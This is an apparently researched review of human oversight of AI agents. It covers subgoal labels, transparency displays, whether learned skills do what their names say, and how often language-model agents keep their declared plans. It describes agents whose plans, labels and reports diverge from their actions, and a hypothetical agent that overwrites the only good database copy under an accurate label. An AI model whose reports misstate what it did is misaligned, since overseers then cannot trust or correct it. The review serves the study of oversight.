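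In the final game, when nobody had an adviser, the two groups that had seen subgoal labels had the lowest costs. Both did significantly better than people who had received bare actions from the unreliable adviser. Das and colleagues found this surprising because everyone had already played four games by then, counting the tutorial. Perhaps the labels had taught people how the actions fit together into meals, which would also help an overseer judge later suggestions. However, the paper reports no significant advantage over people who had never had an adviser, the obvious comparison for a claim about learning.

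The degrees of freedom reported for these tests also don't match the sample size. They depend on how many people a test includes, and 105 people in seven groups should give 98. The paper reports 95 and 101 for the advised games and 67 for the final one. The analysis of the final game seems to have left out about 30 people, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Another 20 people each watched 25 short videos and chose the form of advice they preferred for understanding the chef's next action. They clearly preferred subgoal labels. But every video showed correct actions, so we can't tell from their preference whether labels help when the actions are wrong.

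### The mistakes that a label exposes

The researchers planted errors by replacing the right action for one meal with a random action for a later meal. This kept the bad suggestions from being absurd but also made them unusually easy to spot with a label.

Suppose the salad is due first and the veggie burger last, and both need tomato. The player should be slicing cucumber for the salad, but Molly recommends chopping the tomato for the burger. A player who sees only "chop the tomato" has little reason to object, since the salad needs tomato too. The causal link doesn't help the player spot the mistake either, because it lists the salad among the possible uses. But a player who sees "chop the tomato for the veggie burger" can check the delivery times on the same screen, see that the burger isn't due for a while, and reject the suggestion without knowing anything about cooking.

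This probably explains much of the labels' advantage, but not why it differed between the two games. The shared tomato comes from the Italian-themed game, where the advantage was not significant. With so few players, the difference between the games may be due to chance.

The labels were also always correct, because Das and colleagues defined the subgoals in advance and their program looked up which meal each action was for. Even when Molly's advice was bad, the label gave the true purpose of the bad action. Molly's label therefore reveals the fault, whereas the parcel robot's screen hides it by reading "east wing" while the robot rolls west.

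Many real mistakes happen while an agent is working on the right subgoal. If a cook takes the broth off the heat too early, the label "finish cooking the broth for the soup" is still accurate. Similarly, a software agent might correctly label a step "back up the customer database" and then run a command that overwrites the only good copy. The label matches what the overseer wanted, so it doesn't reveal the mistake, and it may even discourage the overseer from reading the command. Das and colleagues didn't plant errors of this kind, so their result is good evidence that labels can help people notice when an agent is pursuing the wrong subgoal, but not that they can help people notice errors in how it carries out the right one.

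### Building a house with a robot

Working alongside an agent brings a different problem, because time a person spends reading about the agent is time away from their own work. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. A person and a robot had to build a house from 89 pieces. The robot could fetch wood and stone and make tools, but only the person could build.

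The robot had a hierarchical policy. The upper level inferred what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and the lower level used this to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote each level by hand as a small decision tree, so they could display it accurately. Depending on the condition, people saw no explanation, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", or the full decision tree with the current path highlighted. The status phrase is the closest of these to a skill label. In every condition, people could also see the game from the robot's point of view.

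In the first experiment, 48 people watched three episodes of about ten minutes, one with each kind of display. Every two minutes, the researchers stopped the game and tested people's situation awareness, or their grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next.

| Level of awareness | Example question | Status phrase, compared with no explanation | Decision tree, compared with no explanation |
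|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| How the agent decides | Does the robot consider how much wood is in the chest? | Better | Better |
| What will happen next | What will the robot do after its current action? | No significant gain reported | Better |

People also did better with the tree than with the status phrase on questions about how the robot decides, which isn't surprising because the tree contained the answers to many of them. The status phrase improved people's understanding of the robot's decisions but didn't clearly help them predict its next decision. A phrase naming the current skill gives no rule for when the robot will switch to another.

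For the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues recruited 30 people aged 18 to 23 who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each participant built the house alone first, then three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, although all three had the same program. When there was a display, half of the participants saw only the robot's policy, while the other half also saw its inference about what they were doing. The researchers measured performance by how long it took to finish the house.

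Participants' solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers labelled 17 of them "experts" and 13 "novices". The novices built significantly faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. They also built faster with the phrase than with the decision tree, which did not make them significantly faster than having no explanation. The experts built significantly more slowly with an explanation than without one.

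The test statistics imply that, for novices, the type of display accounts for about 30% of the variation in building time left after allowing for differences between people and for which half they were in. For experts, having an explanation accounts for about 12% of the comparable variation. The novices' result is therefore fairly large for such a small group, while the experts' loss is smaller and only just significant. Experts who also saw what the robot inferred they were doing were slower than experts who saw only its policy, which fits the idea that the extra information distracted them.

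Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful robot would do, so reading about it hurt them more than it helped. This is plausible, but the researchers split the participants into experts and novices only after seeing their solo times, and such splits can produce patterns that disappear in a new sample. The terms are also relative, since a "novice" had played for at least 20 hours and an "expert" was a fast student rather than a professional.

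Both experts and novices rated the robot with the decision tree as a better teammate and more intelligent than the robot without an explanation, though the tree didn't help either group build faster. Reported workload didn't differ significantly between displays, so a designer who asked people whether the display was too much would probably have missed the slowdown. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration, but not how well it performed.

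The Minecraft robot had no planted faults, so these results cover only coordination. A display that slows an expert down may still be worth having if it helps the expert stop a serious mistake.

### What operators gain from seeing an agent's reasons

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested similar displays for military operators, pilots and control-room staff. They use the term agent transparency for the principle that a display should show what an agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In one common scheme, the first level shows the agent's goals and proposed actions, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds the predicted outcomes. A subgoal label would belong to the first level. Many of these experiments show some first-level information in every condition, so they mostly measure the effect of adding reasons and predictions.

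In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with help from an agent that recommended two plans for each mission. The agent's preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. People performed better as the display added reasons and predicted outcomes, with no increase in workload or response time. As in the kitchen, the errors were ones the display could help people catch, because someone who knows what the commander wants can compare it with the agent's stated reasons and see what the agent has overlooked.

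*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on agent transparency. The nine that measured situation awareness found either an improvement or no effect. Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. Three found that it made people better at both accepting an agent's right proposals and rejecting its wrong ones. Two studies found faster responses, one found slower responses and one found no difference.

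The review counts results rather than combining them into one estimate, because many studies reported too few statistics. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could still help a lot in some tasks and have no effect, or do harm, in others. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that some experiments found no benefit, and that transparency can make people less accurate by biasing them towards agreement.

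*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) shows this bias most clearly. Students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission after a program recommended one. The program was right 80% of the time. The fuller display showed which vehicle the program rated better on speed, fuel use and how easily others could detect it, and the factors it used to calculate each score.

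In the first experiment, which had 73 participants, people accepted 92% of the correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the simpler one. They did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations with the fuller display, and in fact rejected slightly fewer. In the second experiment, which had 88 participants, people again accepted more of the correct recommendations with the fuller display, but their rejections did not change significantly.

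Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four of their earlier ones. On average, the fuller display raised overall accuracy because people accepted correct advice more often. They also made correct decisions faster, reported lower workload and trusted the machine more. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and their bias towards agreeing increased. The fuller display is therefore valuable if an operator's main fault is ignoring a reliable machine, but it doesn't reduce overreliance.

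The fuller display did contain evidence of the program's mistakes. For example, if the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart of the program's calculations. To catch this, a person had to compare the two, notice the omission, and work out whether it mattered. They had at most 30 seconds for the whole decision. A player in the kitchen, by contrast, only had to notice that the label named a meal due later.

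This difference probably explains why the kitchen labels helped people reject bad advice while the vehicle display didn't, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of error directly. A breakdown seems to help people catch a mistake when one short phrase conflicts with something they already know. If finding the mistake requires several comparisons, many people will take the neat explanation as a reason to agree.

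### Experience and the cost of attention

In 12 of the 17 experiments reviewed by Van de Merwe and colleagues, the participants had no expertise in the task. One of the other studies tested licensed nuclear control-room operators in three experiments. In the first two, information about individual automatic components appeared beside those components on the usual displays, on separate detailed displays, or in spoken messages. The operators responded faster, noticed more problems in the plant and found the task less complex.

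In the third experiment, an automated system started up an entire plant. Separate displays listed what it had done, what it was doing and what it would do next. This is very close to giving a professional an agent's plan as a list of steps. The operators noticed fewer problems in the plant with these displays than without them. They also checked the system's information less often, and their reported workload didn't change. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not easily monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

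Explanations don't always hurt experts, however. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional ship navigators interpret information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, which includes this line of work, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload, and recommends giving operators insight into an autonomous system's reasoning. The navigators' task was to interpret the system, whereas the Minecraft experts were trying to build a house and the nuclear operators were monitoring a plant. Expertise may matter less than whether reading the explanation takes attention away from a more important task.

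Experience with the explanations themselves can also help. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, tested a planning tool that explained conflicts between goals rather than the purpose of each step. In one task, a parent who asked why they couldn't go shopping before sports might learn that it would make a child miss a music lesson. In each of three kinds of task, 20 people had the explanations and 20 did not. Those with explanations tended to find better compromises, particularly if they had used the tool before. A short study may therefore underestimate how useful a display becomes with practice, although some of its information becomes unnecessary as users learn the task.

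Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose when to open a more detailed display, an option that might save attention. Participants opened it on only about 41% of missions, even though it appeared without delay. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it. Participants in the first experiment opened it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate, perhaps because a mission can feel easy when the person has overlooked a problem.

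Adding a confidence score is another way to direct attention, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that confidence information didn't make people more accurate. *Transparent systems, opaque results* likewise found no benefit from showing confidence on every trial, but it found that explaining simple features of the algorithm once, in the instructions, substantially improved the joint performance of person and machine. People read such an explanation before they start, so it doesn't compete with their work later.

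Subgoal labels are therefore most likely to help a newcomer who knows what should happen next but can't tell what a particular action is for. A short label beside that action is quick to read and can reveal that the agent is working on the wrong subgoal. A constant display of steps and reasons may take more attention than it saves for an experienced person with a demanding job of their own. There is no good evidence yet that a correct label helps either of them catch a mistake the agent makes while working on the right subgoal.

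## Do a trained agent's skills do what their names say?

The labels in the kitchen experiment were always correct because the researchers had defined the subgoals in advance. When an agent learns its own skills, the labels may be wrong. For example, option 3 may be named "go to the mail room" even though nothing in the training ensures that it goes there.

### Reward alone doesn't keep skills apart

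Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Every finite problem of this kind has an optimal flat policy. Each state has at least one action that leads to the highest achievable return, and a flat policy can always pick it because the best choice doesn't depend on which skill was running before. A hierarchical policy can match this return but not exceed it, and Klissarov and colleagues note that a fixed set of options may rule out the best behaviour.

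An agent that trains only for reward gains nothing in the end from keeping its skills distinct or making them last. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options (learned skills) trained this way will tend to disappear in the long run. Hierarchy can still make learning faster, but an agent can get that benefit from skills that no person would recognise.

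### How option-critic learns when to stop

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, introduced the best-known method for learning options from reward. The designer chooses only how many options there will be. The agent learns everything else as it acts, without subgoals or extra rewards:

1. The running option ω picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state s′.
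2. The critic, which estimates future return, updates its estimate for that action under that option.
3. The option's policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates.
4. The option's probability of stopping in s′, written β, shifts up or down.
5. The option stops with probability β. If it stops, the upper level picks again and may pick the same option.

The fourth step is the one that causes trouble. Let Q(s′, ω) be the expected return from continuing with ω, and V(s′) the expected return from letting the upper level choose afresh. Arriving in s′ with ω running is then worth

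U(ω, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, ω) + β V(s′) = Q(s′, ω) − β A(s′, ω),

where A = Q − V is the advantage of continuing. If A is negative, a higher β means a higher return. Adding up this effect over all the situations the agent meets gives the stopping gradient:

∂J/∂ϑ = − Σ μ(s′, ω) · ∂β(s′, ω)/∂ϑ · A(s′, ω).

Here J is the expected return, ϑ denotes the stopping rule's parameters, and μ measures how often the agent arrives in s′ while ω is running, giving less weight to later visits.

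If the upper level always picks the option with the highest value, V is the value of that option. A is then zero for the best option and negative for every other one, so the gradient can only raise β or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the office robot is halfway along a corridor with "go to the mail room" running. Continuing is worth 0.89, and switching to another option is worth 0.90. The value on arrival is 0.89 + 0.01β, which is highest at β = 1. The robot gains only 0.01 by stopping, but the reward doesn't penalise stopping. Value estimates also shift throughout training, so most options will probably be worth slightly less than another option in most states at some point, and β rises each time. Once β is 1 everywhere, each option lasts a single step. The hierarchy is then a flat policy with an extra number attached, and the name on the robot's screen describes only that step.

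Bacon and colleagues saw their agent's learned skills, called options, get shorter during training. They expected this because single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. In their Atari experiments, they added 0.01 to the current option's estimated advantage over the alternatives, so that an option slightly worse than the best one would keep running.

Options can also fail in the opposite way, by never stopping. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows a robot's path coloured by option, and the whole path is one colour because a single option ran throughout. That agent is also flat in practice, but its steady display could reassure a person overseeing it.

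Some learned options look meaningful. In a grid of four connected rooms, Bacon and colleagues found that options were more likely to stop near the doorways, where a person might put subgoals. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the "up" button and the other for those with "down". But these are the researchers' own interpretations of a few pictures, and someone reading a name like "go up" would learn little about why the submarine was surfacing.

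### What a switching cost fixes

The usual remedy is to penalize the agent for stopping an option. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, justified this penalty as a deliberation cost, arguing that choosing a new option takes computation and continuing an old one takes hardly any. A penalty of η changes the advantage A in the gradient to A + η.

In the corridor example, a penalty of 0.02 for stopping changes the value on arrival to 0.89 + 0.01β − 0.02β, or 0.89 − 0.01β, so the robot should now continue. If a filing cabinet blocks the corridor and continuing is worth only 0.60, the value is 0.60 + 0.28β and the robot should still stop. But a penalty of 0.40 would keep it pushing at the cabinet. The right penalty depends on the size of the rewards, so a designer has to find it by trial.

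In the Atari experiments, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100% without a cost. With one, options lasted longer, and in Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, they stopped mainly at intersections. A cost of 0.02 raised the final score in Hero from 2,625 to 20,100, but a cost of 0.03 raised it only to 13,490. Harb and colleagues also report better interpretability, based on the coloured paths in Amidar, but they did not test whether the options made the agent easier for other people to follow.

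*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compared several versions of the cost in the four-room grid, each with four options. Its own version sets the cost from the gap in value between the current option and the best alternative. Every agent reached the goal in every test run. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the paper's averages, of how long a screen would show one option before a different one appeared. It differs from the column before it because an agent often stops an option and immediately picks the same one again.

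| Cost of stopping | Steps to the goal | Steps before an option stops | Steps before the screen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 | about 3 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 | about 3 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Falls as the option lasts longer | 68.7 | 27.3 | about 34 |
| Set by the gap in value | 19.1 | 3.0 | about 3 |

The duration-dependent cost produced the long-lasting options that a display needs, but the agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal as it did with no cost. The new method found the shortest routes and doubled how long an option ran, but a person watching the screen would see the name change about as often as before. Ammoura and colleagues say their results provide no evidence that the options have specialised meanings. They also show that the agent can't learn a sensible cost by maximising return, because any cost can only lower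 the return, which makes zero the best cost by that measure.

*The Termination Critic* (2019) trains an option's stopping rule on the distribution of states in which the option ends, rather than on reward. A name like "go to the door" suits an option better if it reliably ends in the same place, but someone still has to find out which place that is.

Committing to a skill until it finishes can also lower reward, even when the skill is well trained. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a small grid world where the agent loses one point per step. An agent that finished each subtask before choosing again, in both training and testing, had an expected return of −12, while one that reconsidered at every step in both had −8. Making the second agent finish each subtask, without retraining it, lowered its return to −14.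 So if a designer trains an agent to reconsider constantly and then makes it stick to the subtask its screen shows, the agent may be readable but do its job worse than one designed to be readable from the start.

### Why hierarchical agents do well anyway

Hierarchical agents sometimes learn tasks on which flat agents make almost no progress. One possible explanation is that they have divided the task into sensible parts. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this explanation against others, using a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through mazes and push blocks.

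Their main hierarchical agent chose a new target position every ten steps, and a lower-level policy moved the legs towards it. Alongside it, they trained a flat "shadow" agent on data that came 30% from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from the shadow's own. The shadow had to learn from individual leg movements, so it should have done badly if choosing among meaningful subgoals made the task easier to learn, but well if the hierarchy mainly helped the robot reach useful places during training. The shadow performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the other, provided that it learned from rewards summed over several steps.

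A second experiment removed the hierarchy. Five agents all trained for the same reward, and the software picked one at random to control the robot for several steps at a time. This method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks, even though the five agents had no separate purposes. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration, meaning that the agent tried a wider and more useful range of behaviour during training. They tested only hierarchies that switch at fixed intervals, and did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks, where meaningful parts might matter more.

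Later work on a very different task supports this. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and found that hierarchy helped through increased exploration rather than long-term reasoning. The agents' upper level sets a weighted mixture of several reward functions instead of picking one skill at a time. A screen that named only the reward function with the largest weight would leave out the others, which could be what an overseer needed to see.

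*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the names of learned options. It tests what extra options contribute in the four-room grid, where option-critic reaches the goal faster as the designer adds them. In a version where each step is penalised, an agent with one option needed about 960 steps on average and an agent with eight needed 117. When Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step, the agent with eight options needed 122 steps, which was not significantly different from 117.

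With the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, learned stopping shortened runs by 12% to 24% when the agent had two options and lengthened them by 11% to 37% when it had eight.

The extra options helped because each option was badly flawed on its own. Option-critic's usual settings in this grid magnify small differences in estimated value by a factor of 250, so in each state an option settles on whichever action first looks good and almost never tries another. A typical option was stuck on an action that no optimal policy would take in about 59% of states, whether there was one option or eight. But the chance that every option was stuck on such an action in a given state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

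The upper level was thus choosing among eight copies of a complete policy, each defective in different places. Someone who noticed that the agent used option 5 mainly in the north-west room might reasonably name it "leave the north-west room". The name would fit the recordings, but option 5 may just be the copy that works there. The upper level also often chose the wrong copy. In 43% of all states, it picked a stuck option when a working one was available.

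Fixing the exploration defect made most of the hierarchy unnecessary. Liu and Jing kept the original reward but had a one-option agent take a random action 10% of the time during the second half of training. Its average route to the goal fell from 307 steps to 55, about the same as the 56 steps an unrepaired agent took with eight options. Most of this evidence comes from one small grid, although neural-network agents in two continuous versions of it also learned the task with one option once they explored properly. The results show that neither good performance nor improvement with more skills is evidence that the skills are meaningful, though they don't show that learned skills are always meaningless.

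### When the upper level writes in words

Robots that write down what they are about to do seem to avoid the naming problem, because the agent supplies the name itself. Most use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Some of these models first write brief reasoning or a subtask, such as "pick up the milk", and then produce movements based partly on that text.

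The written plans of such robots can still differ from the physical outcome of the movements that follow, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a "faithfulness gap". The term covers two different faults. A robot that writes "pick up the milk" and drops the carton was following its plan but did so clumsily, while one that writes the same thing and reaches for the butter was not following its plan. An overseer needs to know about both faults, but only the second makes the text useless as a guide to what the robot is trying to do.

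In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text controls the movement by changing the text. They gave a robot model called DeepThinkVLA a corrupted instruction, but replaced its written reasoning with the reasoning it produces when the instruction is correct. On simulated tasks where only the language determines the goal, this recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corrupted instruction. Wrong text likewise led to wrong movements. The text is therefore a working part of this robot, unlike the learned stopping rule in the four-room grid.

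However, corrupting the text hurt the robot's performance less on three other sets of tasks than on those. When the scene suggests what to do, the robot apparently often does it regardless of the text. Its successes there could mislead an overseer, who might read "put away the bowl", watch the robot correctly put away the plate, and have no way of knowing whether to trust the text or the robot's behaviour next time. The 47.8 points also measure how much the text controls the robot, not how often the robot departs from it. To count departures, a researcher would have to decide which movements would carry out each subtask, and judge clumsy attempts separately.

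The same words can also produce different behaviour depending on when the robot receives them. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot that has misheard its instruction and started to fetch cream cheese instead of milk. A second model watches and supplies the corrected instruction, "put the milk in the basket". But the robot can follow this only from familiar states, and halfway through the wrong task it may be in an unfamiliar one. The method makes the robot retrace its movements to a familiar state before it acts on the correction. If an overseer sees the wrong subtask on the screen and types in the right one, the displayed subtask may change without changing the robot's behaviour.

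### A readable plan inside a flat agent

Most of the evidence so far is about agents with labelled parts that mean less than their labels suggest. By contrast, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found an internal plan in an agent with no built-in skills or stated plan. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so the player has to think ahead.

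The agent's network has three layers of memory, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from a square's numbers what the agent would do there later. One kind of probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square again and from which direction. The other predicted whether it would push a box off the square and in which direction. Probes trained on the network's numbers did far better than probes trained only on the board, so the network contained information about future moves that a simple probe couldn't get from the board.

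The researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent appeared to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate. The arrows still had mistakes, such as a missing step in an otherwise complete route.

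This evidence doesn't prove that the agent uses the plan. The corridor-following robot's behaviour also fitted a simple explanation for a week. To test whether the agent does use the plan, Bush and colleagues altered it. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added two sets of numbers to the network's memory. According to the probes, one set stands for "never go here" on the short route, and the other stands for the first move of the long route. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made changes of similar size based on random probes.

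| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way: plan altered | Random change | Agent pushes a box the long way: plan altered | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in most cases, and their success varied widely between random probes, so simply disturbing the network can sometimes produce the predicted behaviour. The walking results are well above that level in every layer. The box-pushing result in the first layer is weaker, at 56% against 32% for random changes.

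This is good evidence that the arrows show something the agent acts on, at least in the puzzles tested. There were 200 of each type, made by reflecting and rotating 25 hand-made ones. Sokoban suits the method unusually well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and a plan is a set of directions on squares. A software agent's plan to "tidy up the customer records" has no board to map onto, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan like this.

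### The test for a name

The Sokoban experiment provides a standard for any named skill. Changing the named part should change the agent's behaviour as the name predicts, and a change of similar size elsewhere should not have the same effect.

The test needs a definite prediction, and for a subgoal Nica, Khetarpal and Precup (2022), in *The Paradox of Choice*, supply one. Their definition says that an option fulfils its intended subgoal g from state s if

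P(the agent reaches g before the option stops, starting from s) > ε,

where ε is a threshold that the designer picks. Their example is an option for picking up a blue object within five steps, which succeeds from nearby squares and fails from distant ones. A name can therefore be true in one part of the environment and false in another. Suppose that "go to the mail room" succeeds in 97 of 100 runs from the corridor but in only 12 of 100 from the stairwell. With ε = 0.9, the screen should show that name only when the robot starts from the corridor.

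This measures whether the option reaches its destination, but not whether it is aiming for that destination or just following the widest corridor. To find out, a developer could switch the option on at an unusual moment, block the usual route, or move the destination. Suppose somebody moves the addressee's desk across the room while the office robot is running its "carry to the desk" option. If the name is accurate, the robot will go to the desk's new position. If it delivers the parcel to the empty spot by the window instead, the option has failed under that name. It might well pass as "carry to the window", and an overseer given that name could have predicted where the parcel would go.

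## Do language-model agents do what their plans and reports say?

Someone has to name a learned skill and then check that the name matches what the skill does. A language-model agent instead describes its own behaviour in ordinary words, in a plan before it acts and a report when it finishes. Anyone can compare both with a record of its actions that the agent didn't write.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The model receives the request with a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It usually writes a short plan, then a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read config.py". The surrounding software carries out the call, adds the result to the text and gives everything back to the model, which writes the next call. This loop may run for a few turns or several hundred. It ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another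 call, and that message is the self-report.

The software saves every call in the action log. The log has gaps. For example, it shows that the agent ran a script, but not necessarily everything the script changed. It's still good enough to check whether the agent did what it planned and whether it did what it later reported.

### How often a run keeps to its plan

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared agents' plans with their logs on four sets of tasks: household tasks in a text-only world (ALFWorld), tasks on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena), and problems from real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which was among the strongest models of 2026.

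The model first wrote a plan, which stayed in its text while it worked through the ordinary loop. Nothing forced it to follow the plan. Afterwards, a program removed any plan steps that didn't call for an action and tried to match each remaining step to an action in the log. A run counted as following its plan only if every remaining step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. Extra actions between the matches were allowed.

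In one example, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent found no mug on the first countertop, took one from the second and then did the rest in order. Under this rule, the detour is an extra action and doesn't break the plan. But the agent would have broken the plan if it had not cleaned the mug, even if it had done the other five steps.

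| Tasks | Number of tasks | DeepSeek-V4 kept its plan | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | 1,341 | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | 204 | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The agents broke their plans more often than they kept them, except for two models on WebArena. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three sets of tasks, which excludes Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench.

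Qwen3.6's rates fall steeply as plans get longer. The other two models show much the same decline, apart from small rises on SWE-bench.

| Steps in the plan | Under 4 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| WebArena | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |

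Some of this fall comes from the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose an agent has a 77% chance of carrying out each step, regardless of how long the plan is. It would then carry out every step in about 31% of plans with 4–5 steps, 18% of those with 6–7 and 10% of those with 8–10. These figures almost exactly match the Mind2Web row, so there is no sign that agents carry out each step less reliably on those tasks when the plan is longer. The ALFWorld rates fall faster than this calculation predicts, so something else goes wrong there. One possible cause is the limit of 24 actions per task, which a long plan can easily exhaust if the agent has to search for things.

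The cause makes little difference to an overseer. Someone who approves a ten-step plan from one of these agents and expects it to carry out all ten steps in order will usually be wrong.

The exact percentages are less reliable than they look. Two people independently judged whether the agent had kept its plan in 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and they agreed on only 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other. Oota and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the program is about as reliable as a person, but it also means that people often disagree about whether an agent followed its plan. The program also checks only whether the agent attempted a step, not whether the attempt worked.

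### Making the software enforce the plan

In the ordinary loop, a plan is only more text for the model to read. Oota and colleagues also built four programs that use the plan to control what the agent does next. The first takes the agent through a fixed list of steps. The second has the agent carry out one step and then revise the rest. The third splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers. The fourth has the model write several plans, usually three or four, runs each from a fresh start, and has a language model choose the best result.

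| How DeepSeek-V4 worked | Tasks solved on ALFWorld | Tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no plan | 44% | 38% |
| Ordinary loop, plan as text | 48% | 36% |
| Fixed list of steps | 56% | 37% |
| One step at a time, revising the rest | 63% | 40% |
| Subgoals for separate workers | 84% | 44% |
| Several plans, best result chosen | 92% | 40% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. But the 92% comes from the program with several plans, which gets several attempts at each task. The best program with one attempt per task solved 84%. When the researchers gave the ordinary loop three attempts and the same judge, the program with several plans still solved 12 to 38 percentage points more of the ALFWorld tasks, depending on the model, so extra attempts explain only part of its lead.

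Following a written list exactly helped least, with a gain of 8 points on ALFWorld and about 1 point on SWE-bench. The larger gains came from programs that let the agent revise its plan, divided the work, or tried several plans. The results are therefore weak evidence that agents fail because they stray from their plans. They are better evidence that software can organise agents' work more effectively than a paragraph of text can.

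The researchers also picked the best program for each set of tasks after seeing the results. When DeepSeek-V4 chose the kind of plan itself, it solved 72% of the tasks on ALFWorld, 42% on SWE-bench and 46% on WebArena. It solved slightly more of the WebArena tasks, 47%, with the plan as plain text.

Even when software enforces the order of a plan's steps, a run can reach its limit before the last one. When separate workers handled the subgoals, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its plan on only 37% of the ALFWorld tasks, although it solved 84% of them. Many of the planned steps were evidently unnecessary. A progress display could therefore correctly show "step 9 of 13" on a task the agent had already finished.

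### Good plans and correct reasoning can still mislead

An overseer who reads a plan before the agent starts will probably ask whether it looks sensible. In the ALFWorld runs, a language model graded each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. The grades had almost no relation to success on individual tasks, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ordinary loop averaged 2.84, but the agent failed on more than half of the tasks. A human might judge plans better than the grading model did, but most of these plans evidently read well.

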